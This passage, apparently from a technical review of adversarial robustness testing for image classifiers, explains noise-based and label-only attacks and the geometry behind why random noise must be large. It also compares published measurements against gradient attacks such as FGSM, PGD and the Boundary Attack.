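A tester can find out whether the loss of contrast or the noise matters by running the two parts separately. Foolbox includes a contrast reduction attack that moves a picture towards a chosen grey level, by default 0.5, in 1,000 steps. With that default it produces x + ε(½ − x), which is the blend without its noise term. If blending changes a label at ε = 0.30 but contrast reduction alone needs ε = 0.90, then the loss of contrast at 0.30 was not enough by itself and the noise was necessary.

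### Why blending never leaves the permitted range

Each blend is a weighted average of x and n, so its values lie between theirs. Since x and n are both in the permitted range, every blend is too, and in exact arithmetic the program never has to clip. According to a comment in Baidu's code, the code includes a clipping step only because computers store numbers with limited precision, which can push a result slightly outside the range.

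Plain additive uniform noise lacks this property. It adds a random amount to each value, say between −0.15 and 0.15, without first pulling the picture towards grey. On a mid-grey picture this is identical to blending at ε = 0.30, but on a white pixel the results differ. Half of the additive draws push the value above 1, and clipping returns it to 1, so the pixel stays pure white half the time and averages 0.9625. Blending spreads the value evenly between 0.7 and 1, with an average of 0.85.

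Clipping also makes additive noise smaller than the tester intended, especially on pictures with large black or white areas. Version 3 of Foolbox therefore offers two kinds of additive uniform noise with a fixed L2 size. One has the chosen size before clipping, and the other, called "clipping-aware", has it afterwards. The additive attack in version 1.8 searched for the smallest noise that works by raising the noise level step by step, but neither of the version 3 attacks does this.

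Geirhos and colleagues used additive noise in their comparison of people and networks. Their noise widths don't translate directly into blending weights, because blending in more noise also lowers the image's contrast.

### Linear and binary search

The second phase tries up to 1,000 values of ε to locate the change of label to within 0.001. A binary search would reach the same resolution in 10 queries, since ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts. Binary search was unreliable for the salt-and-pepper attack in MindArmour because every attempt used fresh noise. With a fixed noise image, the blended attack doesn't have this problem, because each ε has one label as long as the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture.

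Many stronger label-only attacks do search this way. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) ends such a search on the side of the boundary with the changed label, so the final picture always counts as a success. The method must locate the boundary to within d raised to the power −3/2 of the starting distance, which is about one part in 58 million for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. This search reaches that precision in 26 queries, while a linear search might need 58 million.

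*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives about 20 queries per direction as the usual number needed for a precision of 0.001. This is twice the number for ε, but it would fit a precision measured as a distance, since narrowing an L2 distance of 112 to 0.001 takes 17 halvings.

Binary search needs so few queries because it relies on the label changing only once along the line. The line below crosses the decision boundary three times. Each "o" marks a stretch with the original label and each "#" a stretch with a different one.

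```
oooooooooo######ooooooooooooooo###################
0         0.20  0.32           0.62              1
```

The linear search starts at 0 and finds the changed label at ε = 0.20, after 200 queries. On the mid-grey picture, that is an L2 size of about 22. The binary search starts at 0.5, gets the original label and discards the lower half of the range. Its next queries, at 0.75 and 0.625, both get a different label, and after ten queries it settles on 0.62, an L2 size of about 69. The label does change there, but the search has missed the nearest crossing and reports about three times as much noise as necessary.

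If the first "#" stretch had included 0.5, the binary search would have found it. Whether the search finds the nearest crossing depends on where its midpoints fall.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, combine the two methods. When they know nothing about a direction, they take equal steps along it until the label changes, then run a binary search inside the last step. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which builds on their work, warns that binary search alone is valid only within a small region near a known crossing. Applied to the line above with steps of 0.05, the combined search does well:

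| Search | Most queries on any line | Final precision in ε | Queries on this line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Binary, 10 halvings | 10 | about 0.001 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Steps of 0.05, then 6 halvings | 26 | about 0.0008 | 10 | 0.20 |

The combined search is only sure to find a stretch of ε values that change the label if the stretch is at least as wide as the search's steps. It would miss a label change that occurs only between ε = 0.21 and 0.24, because that stretch falls between two queries. The linear search can also miss a stretch, but only one narrower than 0.001.

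Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, followed the output of a 12-layer network along straight lines between pictures of ships and planes. Most of the lines crossed the decision boundary at most once. Multiple crossings were more frequent among test pictures than among training pictures. They also examined the lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of these lines left the "ship" region. Each of those must cross the boundary at least twice, because both ends are classified as ships.

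This suggests that binary search usually finds the nearest crossing but misses it often enough to matter in a benchmark. The evidence is indirect, because the network distinguished only two classes and worked from 200 numbers summarising each picture, and every line ran between two photographs. A line from a photograph to a noise image passes through pictures unlike anything in the training data, where the label could change more or less often.

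Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also explain how to choose fine enough steps. The Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's outputs can change with distance, determines how closely spaced the test points must be. They could compute a bound on this constant from the network's weights, but an attacker who sees only labels can't and has to guess a step size.

*Closing the Gap* (2023) raises a different concern about binary searches that start from a heavily distorted picture. In a targeted attack, the search may end on a boundary between the target label and a third label, far from the region of the original. An untargeted search can't have this problem because it raises the lower end of its range only when a picture still has the original label, so the crossing it finds always has that label on one side.

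For a tester with a model on their own computer, 1,000 queries take little time, and a linear search gives the more dependable upper bound. An attacker who pays for each query has more reason to use fewer. After the linear or combined search finds a crossing along one noise image, the attacker can screen the next noise image with a single query, by blending it to the same L2 size and checking whether the label changes. If it does, the new direction is at least as good and worth a closer search. Otherwise, the attacker can drop it, at the risk of missing a narrow stretch closer to the original where the label does change. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* uses a similar shortcut, testing two directions at the same distance and discarding one as soon as it fails. It also replaces some of the halvings with small reductions, because halving a distance already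 close to the minimum mostly wastes queries.

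## Why random noise must be large, and how little extra draws help

A gradient-based attack can often change a label with a perturbation too faint to see, whereas random noise usually has to be obvious to do so. Most of this gap comes from geometry. An image with d values can change in d independent directions. If only one of them leads to another label, nearly all of the random noise's length lies along the others.

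### The factor of √d

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels. It multiplies each value in the picture by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant c, and picks the label from the sign of the total:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c.

The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. Moving the picture parallel to this surface leaves the score unchanged, so only movement along the list of weights, w, matters. The smallest perturbation that changes the label goes straight along w, and its L2 size is

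ρ = |score| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w. A gradient-based attack finds this direction immediately, because the gradient of the score is w itself.

A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction has d entries whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so the square of its component along w averages 1/d, and the component is typically about 1/√d long. To cover the distance ρ along w, the whole perturbation therefore has to be about √d times as long as the best one. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. If the best perturbation has an L2 size of 0.3, random noise needs a size of about 116, which is slightly more than the distance from a mid-grey picture to a complete noise image.

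Neither noise attack draws its directions in quite this way, but the ratio is the same. Suppose the noise adds an independent amount to each value, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The noise then has a length of about s√d, and its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of s, whether that direction involves ten pixels or all of them. The ratio of the two is again √d.

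When the three colours share each salt-and-pepper draw, the three values of a mid-grey pixel move together, so the noise can only make the pixel lighter or darker. If the classifier's weights are equal in all three colours, the factor falls to √50,176, which is 224. If the three weights add up to zero in every pixel, this noise never changes the score. For weights with no particular pattern, the factor stays near 388.

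### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d result for linear classifiers. Since no single length works for every draw, they fixed a failure rate τ and asked how long the noise can be while changing the label in at most that share of draws. For τ below 1/12, they showed that this length, averaged over pictures, lies between

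√d / √(2 ln(2/τ)) and √d / √(1 − 12τ)

times the average length of the best perturbation. At τ = 1% and d = 150,528, the limits are 119 and 414.

They also measured the gap on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s. The best perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.08, and the random noise that changed the label in 1% of draws had a size of 0.97, about 12 times as much. That is almost as large as the pictures themselves, which had an L2 size of 1. The theory predicts about the same ratio, because √d is 28 for 28 × 28 pixels and a normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in 1% of draws, which gives 28/2.33, or 12. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on polynomials of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of about 11 and 10.

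*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries and to a mixture of random and deliberate noise. In the mixed case, the attacker finds the best combination of m randomly chosen directions. The perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the best one overall. This factor is √d for ordinary random noise (m = 1) and falls to 1 when the attacker can use every direction (m = d).

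The extension requires a boundary with little curvature. Curvature is measured by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. That radius must be at least about 5d/m times the distance ρ, which is more than 750,000ρ for a single random direction (m = 1) at d = 150,528.

The experiments covered four networks, with 1,000 pictures for each. When m is a hundredth of d, the formula predicts a factor of 10. The averages were 10.4 for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and 10.5 and 11.0 for two smaller networks. These results strongly support the formula, but a hundredth of d is still about 1,500 directions on an ImageNet picture. The table doesn't include m = 1, which is the case that matters for the noise attacks and has the strictest condition on curvature.

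### Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise in one theorem

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, tested purely random noise and covered several kinds of it in a single theorem. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball, meaning all perturbations up to a certain size, and vary the measure of size. Write a for the order of the measure:

‖v‖ₐ = (|v₁|ᵃ + |v₂|ᵃ + … + |v_d|ᵃ)^(1/a).

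An order of 2 gives the L2 size. An order of 1 gives the sum of all the changes, and as a grows without limit the measure approaches the L∞ size. Let ρₐ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Rₐ the size at which random noise changes it in a share τ of draws. For a linear classifier, the theorem states that

ζ₁ · F ≤ Rₐ / ρₐ ≤ ζ₂ · F, with F = d^(1/a) · ‖w‖_b / ‖w‖₂ and 1/a + 1/b = 1.

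The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on τ but not on the picture or on d. Random noise must be larger than the best perturbation by a factor F that depends only on the number of values, the measure and the weights. A classifier that uses only one value shows why the weights matter. If a is infinite, its F is 1, because the other 150,527 values are irrelevant and the noise is as likely as an attacker to move the important one.

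For weights that point in a random direction, F settles down to simple expressions when d is large:

| Order a | Noise that it models | F | F at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sparse, such as salt-and-pepper | √(2d ln d) | about 1,900 |
| 2 | equal in all directions | √d | 388 |
| ∞ | dense and uniform | √(2d/π) | 310 |

The factor for salt-and-pepper noise is larger by √(2 ln d), or about 4.9. Each row compares random noise with the best perturbation in that row's own measure, and with an order of 1 the best perturbation is unusually efficient because it puts the entire change into the value with the largest weight. In L2, noise from the order-1 ball needs the same factor of √d as any other, so the larger factor does not mean that salt-and-pepper noise needs an L2 size five times that of blended noise. Noise from the order-1 ball is also only a rough model of the attack, since it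 changes every value at least slightly, while real salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels unchanged.

For deep networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary is locally almost flat. They define this using two copies of the flat surface that touches the boundary at the point closest to the picture, one shifted towards the picture by a fraction γ of the distance ρₐ and the other shifted away by the same amount. Near the picture, every point before the first copy must keep the original label, and every point beyond the second must have a different one. The theorem then holds with its lower limit multiplied by 1 − γ and its upper limit by 1 + γ. The condition has to hold as far out as the random noise reaches, which can be hundreds of times the distance to the boundary, though a few draws can violate it without affecting the result.

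Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 1,000 pictures and τ = 1.5%. They used the same constant to predict how much noise of various orders VGG-19, a 19-layer network, tolerates on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were accurate for every order they tried. In L2, the fitted formula gives 0.51√d, or about 198, while the normal distribution alone gives 388/2.17, or 179.

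Two further experiments tested VGG-19 on more photographs. The first reduced the number of brightness levels, which adds an error much like dense uniform noise. Over 8,000 photographs, the formula approximated well how few levels the network could tolerate, and most photographs kept their label with only 3 bits per value, or 8 levels instead of 256. The second experiment added noise only to nearly white pixels. For τ = 15%, the theory predicted a ratio of noise to best perturbation between ½√d and 2√d, which is 194 to 776. The ratio stayed roughly within this range for most of the 30,000 photographs but exceeded it for some with large white areas. White pixels often belong to the background, and the network probably relies on them less than the theory assumes.

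### What more draws buy

An attacker who can't aim can still try again. The part of the noise along w follows a bell curve, so a few draws point towards the boundary much better than average. For noise of length L, the share of draws that cross a flat boundary is Φ(−ρ√d/L), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At d = 150,528:

| Noise length L | Share of draws that change the label |
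|---|---|
| 50ρ | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100ρ | 0.005% |
| 200ρ | 2.6% |
| 388ρ | 16% |
| 776ρ | 31% |

The share never exceeds 50%, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. In practice, the blended attack avoids these directions by first finding a noise image that already has another label.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula in reverse, to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise. Suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors in 1% of draws on a 32 × 32 colour image. The noise has a length of about 5.5, but the formula places the boundary only 0.23 from the image.

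The best of k draws has a component along w of at most about √(2 ln k) standard deviations, so the necessary length falls from √d·ρ to roughly √d·ρ/√(2 ln k). The logarithm keeps this gain very small. For realistic k, √(2 ln k) also somewhat overstates the gain. At 1,000 draws it gives 3.72, while the best draw actually averages 3.24.

| Draws k | √(2 ln k) | Average best draw | Remaining factor |
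|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 252 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 120 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 101 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 80 |

A thousand draws reduce the factor from 388 to about 120, but a million only reduce it to 80, and reaching 60 would take more than ten billion.

Combining random directions is far more effective than sampling them separately, but the two noise attacks only sample. By the formula for mixed noise, an attacker who finds the best combination of ten random directions needs a factor of √(d/10), or 123, which is about what a thousand separate draws achieve. With the best combination of a thousand directions, the factor would be 12.

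Neither attack gets the full benefit of its draws. The blended attack follows one noise image, so for this purpose k is 1. The salt-and-pepper search makes many draws, but most of the early ones are at densities p with almost no chance of success. For a mid-grey picture with the boundary at an L2 distance of 0.3 and noise drawn separately for every value, the share of draws that change the label is 0.1% at p = 0.04, 3% at p = 0.10 and 16% at p = 0.36. A search in steps of 0.001 has an even chance of succeeding by about p = 0.097, where the noise has an L2 size of 60, or 200 times the minimum. Steps a tenth as large would lower the noise size to about 47, or 156 times the minimum, but would take roughly six times as many queries.

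Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a limit on lucky draws that doesn't rely on the bell curve. For a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation of size up to L changes the label is at most

½ (1 − ρ²/L²)^(d/2).

If L is ten times ρ and d is 150,528, this probability is less than 1 in 10³²⁸. An attacker could not realistically make enough queries to find such a draw.

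They also tested this by finding a successful perturbation along the gradient for each picture, then drawing 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as large. On ImageNet, at least one of the 2,000 worked for 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures with ResNet50 and for 1.4% with VGG-19. On CIFAR-10, in tasks with only two labels, the typical figure was about 41% at ten times the size and 2.6% at five times.

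These results confirm that random noise is much weaker, but the success rates are far higher than the formula allows. For CIFAR-10, where √d is 55, the best of 2,000 draws should still need about 16 times the minimum distance. A likely reason for the gap is that Sutton and colleagues overestimated the minimum by following the gradient in a straight line from the original picture. If the true distance were half their figure, noise at ten times their figure would be twenty times the minimum, and success would be unsurprising. The ImageNet successes would require a roughly elevenfold overestimate or a boundary that isn't flat.

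### Clipping and lost contrast

The derivation puts no limit on the size of a perturbation, but no permitted change to the mid-grey picture has an L2 size above 194. If the nearest boundary is more than 0.5 away, typical random noise would have to be larger than 194 to cross it. Blended noise ends at a size of 112, so its limit is a distance of about 0.29.

Both attacks can still change labels on pictures further from the boundary than that, because the loss of contrast is the same in every draw and the factor of √d doesn't apply to it. In a picture whose values spread evenly from 0 to 1, lost contrast and random noise contribute equally to the length of a blended perturbation. In a typical draw, only 1/388 of the random part's length lies along w, so the lost contrast affects the score more than the noise does once more than 1/388 of its own length lies along w. The lost contrast can also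 push the picture away from the boundary, and it then does so in every draw. Salt-and-pepper noise removes less contrast for its size, so it depends more on chance.

The effect of lost contrast varies with the network. In tests by Ford and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified about 85% of pictures correctly at the most severe loss of contrast, while a network trained on adversarial examples managed only 55%. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 averaged 45% accuracy with reduced contrast and 38% with salt-and-pepper noise, over five levels of severity. Training it on noisy pictures raised its accuracy with salt-and-pepper noise to 66% but lowered its accuracy with reduced contrast to 39%. Blended noise may therefore still fool a model made resistant to random noise, because blending also reduces contrast.

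### Curved boundaries

Even a slight curve in the boundary matters at a distance of 388ρ. If the boundary curves equally in all directions with radius r, it departs from a flat boundary by about dρ²/(2r) at that distance. This is less than ρ only if r is more than 75,000 times the distance to the boundary.

Real boundaries bend towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. A random perturbation has a small component in each direction, so the bends largely cancel. Their net effect on random noise depends on the average curvature, which can be close to zero even when the boundary curves sharply in a few directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found both kinds of bend at every boundary point they examined in CIFAR-10 networks. The curvature was notably smaller within random sets of directions than within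 sets chosen by an attack. In ordinarily trained networks the average tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary curves away from the picture and random noise has to be longer.

Another of their findings helps the attacker. They searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions, and the distance grew only slowly. A single flat boundary couldn't produce this result, because moving at right angles to w never reaches it. If 50 separate flat boundaries lay at the same distance in 50 such directions, one random draw would have 50 chances to cross a boundary, and the factor of 388 would fall to about 172. However, Paiton and colleagues had to discard many random combinations of these directions, up to 60% for the ordinary network, because the boundary lay outside the permitted range of pixel values.

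Comparisons of noise errors with boundary distances suggest that the flat model works well on average but is unreliable for single pictures. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that causes 1% errors and the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based attack could find. For most pictures, the relationship between the two was close to that predicted for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network deviated most. Its boundaries were further away than its noise errors implied, so the gap between random and deliberate perturbations was smaller for that network.

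The flat-boundary estimate can be far off for a single image. Noise with a length of 31.4 changed the label of a panda photograph to "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which would put a flat boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an untargeted attack produced "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, the same random noise should have produced that label in about 38% of draws. The indri region is probably narrow or curves away, so random noise seldom hits it.

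*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the linear case from classification to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label. It shows that the extra error from having to withstand nearly all random perturbations vanishes as d grows, while the extra error from having to withstand the worst perturbation doesn't.

### High-frequency patterns

Many networks react strongly to high frequencies, meaning fine, rapidly alternating patterns. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one regular wave pattern at a time to every picture. An ordinary ImageNet network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns with an L2 size of 15.7 pushed its error rate above 90%. An attack using such a pattern needs no gradient and only one query per picture.

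Noise with independent values spreads its length evenly over all frequencies, so although it contains plenty of fine detail, its part along any single pattern is still only about 1/√d of the total. For a linear classifier, it therefore makes no difference whether w is a fine pattern or a coarse one. An attacker benefits only by concentrating the noise where the classifier is sensitive, which salt-and-pepper and blended noise don't do. If the noise used just 1% of the available patterns and w lay entirely among them, the factor would fall from 388 to 39.

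The best choice of pattern would also depend on the classifier's training data and training method. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while one trained on photographs of house numbers was sensitive only to low ones. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), noise succeeded more often as its share of high frequencies rose, and adversarial training greatly reduced this weakness. *AugMix* (2019) reports error rates above 80% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under high-frequency patterns, and much lower sensitivity after training on mixtures of distorted pictures.

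## Measured comparisons with gradient attacks and with refined label-only attacks

The √d law predicts that random noise must be far larger than the best perturbation, and most published measurements fit this prediction. In the exceptions, noise does better than a gradient-based attack, usually because the attack is faulty or the network masks its gradients.

### How gradient attacks choose a direction

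The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once. It then moves every value in the picture by the same amount, η, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + η · sign(gradient).

Suppose three values have gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.01, and η is 0.01. FGSM adds 0.01 to the first value, subtracts 0.01 from the second and adds 0.01 to the third. If the loss is nearly linear over this distance, it rises by about 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01), or 0.0071. If the signs of the changes were chosen at random in a large picture, most of these contributions would cancel. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient because an L∞ limit allows every value to change by the full η, however small its gradient.

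Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a loss that curves. After each step, it projects the perturbation back within the permitted size. With an L∞ limit, the projection clips any value that has moved too far from the original. With an L2 limit, each step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the perturbation if it is too long. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is an older name for essentially the same attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, tested networks for handwritten digits with 100 steps of 0.01 inside an L∞ limit of 0.3.

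The comparisons below include two other gradient-based attacks. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long optimisation that balances perturbation size against progress towards a wrong label.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues judged in 2017 that a line search in a random direction gives very visible perturbations, "orders of magnitude larger" than those of typical gradient-based, score-based or transfer-based attacks. They gave no figures for this comparison. They designed the Boundary Attack to find smaller perturbations from the same information, the predicted label alone.

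Like the blended attack, it starts from a uniform noise image with a different label. From there it walks towards the original picture:

1. Draw a random perturbation and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original.
2. Adjust the result so that its distance from the original stays the same, which makes this a sideways step. Query the classifier.
3. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again.
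4. Keep the new picture if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the length of both its sideways steps and its steps towards the original image. If the sideways steps are so short that the boundary is nearly flat across them, about half should keep the wrong label, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do. It also shortens the steps towards the original when too many fail, and it has converged once these steps are close to zero.

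Each sideways step in the Boundary Attack is as random as a draw of salt-and-pepper noise. The attack does much better because it continues from each successful step, whereas the salt-and-pepper search starts again from the original picture each time.

Brendel and colleagues compared it with three gradient-based attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by d.

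| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.042 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepFool | 0.0043 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.0022 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boundary Attack | 0.0036 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

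The last three columns show results for ImageNet networks. For ResNet-50, the medians correspond to L2 sizes of about 0.39 for FGSM, 0.11 for DeepFool, 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.12 for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, can therefore find perturbations about as small as those found by good gradient-based attacks.

The Boundary Attack needs far more computation than gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, while DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradients, and Carlini and Wagner's attack about 16,000 of each. An attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop the Boundary Attack much earlier. The starting noise made little difference in ten runs on one picture, which ended at essentially two perturbations of similar size.

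### Plain noise on ImageNet

The table has no row for plain noise, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* provides data for estimating one. The paper compares ways of choosing the first direction for a label-only attack on a ResNet-50. With uniform noise as the first direction, the median distance to the boundary was 48.6 in L2 and 0.318 in L∞.

The usual way to find such a starting point is to run the blended attack with a binary search instead of a linear one. In a photograph with both dark and light areas, at least one black value will almost certainly be blended with a nearly white noise value, so the L∞ size of a blend is close to its blending weight ε. The median ε was therefore probably about 0.32. For a picture whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that weight gives an L2 size of about 50, close to the measured 48.6.

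*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reports median L2 perturbation sizes between 0.13 and 0.24 for gradient-based attacks on a ResNet-50. The blended noise was about 200 to 370 times as large. The upper figure is close to √d, which is 388, but the match is partly coincidence because the measurements come from separate tests in two papers and blending also lowers the image's contrast.

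Other simple starting directions were no better. Gaussian noise reached the boundary at a median L2 size of 46.7, and moving towards a real photograph with a different label reached it at 54.2.

Shaping the noise helped more. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* divides the picture into small blocks and measures how strongly each frequency varies across the blocks. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each change. The resulting pattern takes no queries to make and reached the boundary at a median of 26.1 in L2 and 0.069 in L∞. That is about half the L2 size of uniform noise and less than a quarter of its L∞ size, but more than 100 times the L2 size of the gradient-based perturbations.

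### Noise and the Pointwise Attack on MNIST

Schott and colleagues ran noise and gradient-based attacks on the same MNIST networks. The table shows the median perturbation sizes for an ordinary network and for one that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. FGM is the L2 version of FGSM, and ∞ means the attack failed on at least half of the pictures.

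| Attack | What it uses | Measure | Ordinary network | Madry network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | labels | L2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Pointwise Attack | labels | L2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Boundary Attack | labels | L2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| FGM | gradient | L2 | 1.4 | ∞ |
| DeepFool | gradient | L2 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| BIM | gradient | L2 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | labels | L0 | 44 | 13.5 |
| Pointwise Attack, ten runs | labels | L0 | 9 | 4 |

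On the ordinary network, Gaussian noise had to be nearly five times as large as the BIM perturbation. At an L2 limit of 1.5, the network still classified 96% of pictures correctly under Gaussian noise, but only 13% under BIM.

Under the √d law, the ratio for these small images would be 28. The gap is probably smaller because the noise attack keeps the best of many draws, and because clipped noise can only brighten the black background, so its effect doesn't average out.

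Salt-and-pepper noise changed a median of 44 of the 784 pixels, or 5.6%. About half the specks have no effect on images that are almost purely black and white, so the noise density was probably around 11%.

Schott and colleagues had no gradient-based attack for L0, but they introduced a better label-only one. Their Pointwise Attack first adds salt-and-pepper noise until the label changes. It then restores the altered pixels to their original values one at a time, querying the classifier after each and putting the noise back if the label becomes correct again. It repeats this until it can't restore any more pixels.

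On the ordinary network, this reduced the median number of changed pixels from 44 to 9, so most of the original changes were unnecessary. With a limit of 12 changed pixels, the network's accuracy was 91% under salt-and-pepper noise and 19% under the Pointwise Attack.

Restoring any one pixel in the final set brings back the original label, but a different, smaller set might also change the label. The set found depends on the initial noise and the order of the resets, so repeated runs help. The perturbation can also remain large in L2, because each remaining pixel may have changed by the full range of pixel values. Nine pixels that flip between black and white have an L2 size of 3, almost three times that of the BIM perturbation.

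### Accuracy at a fixed noise limit

Maini and colleagues measured how many pictures a network still classifies correctly when every attack has the same limit. They ran most attacks ten times on each of 1,000 test pictures and counted a picture as correct only if no run changed its label. Up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and restarts mattered especially for attacks that don't use gradients.

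The networks had all gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images perturbed by PGD during training. Each network in the table was trained against one measure of perturbation size. The limits here are 10 for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, measured in L1, the sum of the absolute changes. On a mid-grey colour picture, an L1 size of 12 is enough to turn eight pixels black or white.

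| Data and training | No attack | PGD (L1) | Salt-and-pepper | Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 99.1% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| MNIST, L2 | 99.2% | 51.1% | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| MNIST, L1 | 99.3% | 74.6% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 83.3% | 16.5% | 63.4% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 90.2% | 49.2% | 74.2% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 73.3% | 69.1% | 35.5% | 8.4% |

In four of the six rows, PGD did the most damage, followed by the Pointwise Attack and then random noise, as expected. Random noise did as much damage as PGD on the MNIST network trained for L∞, and far more than PGD on the CIFAR-10 network trained for L1.

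The Boundary Attack fits the same pattern in L2. At an L2 limit of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network trained for L2 had 89.8% accuracy under Gaussian noise, 67.9% under the Boundary Attack and 62.1% under PGD. At an L2 limit of 2.0, the MNIST network trained for L∞ had 18.2% accuracy under the Boundary Attack and 68.8% under PGD.

### When noise beats a gradient attack

At equal perturbation size, noise should not change more labels than a gradient-based attack, because any perturbation that noise finds by chance is also available to the gradient-based attack, which uses much better information to search. If noise does change more labels, the gradient-based attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

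If a noise attack beats a gradient attack, the most likely explanation is gradient masking, although the gradient attack may also have had poor settings or too few steps. The distance measure must also suit both attacks. FGSM will always score badly in L0 because it changes nearly every pixel.

On the Madry network, Gaussian noise with a median L2 size of 5.4 did better than FGM, which failed on most pictures, and DeepFool, which needed 9.0. BIM was only slightly better than noise, at 4.8. Adversarial training had raised the distance found by BIM from 1.1 to 4.8, but the distance found by noise only from 5.2 to 5.4, which suggests that the boundary was about as close as before. The Boundary Attack confirmed this with a median of 1.4.

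Better gradient-based attacks later exposed the same weakness. In the 2019 tests by Brendel and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a median of 3.24 on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, while a new attack reached 1.15. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a picture that already has another label and follows the boundary towards the original, but it uses the gradient to choose each step. It works better because gradients tend to be more reliable near the boundary than at the original picture.

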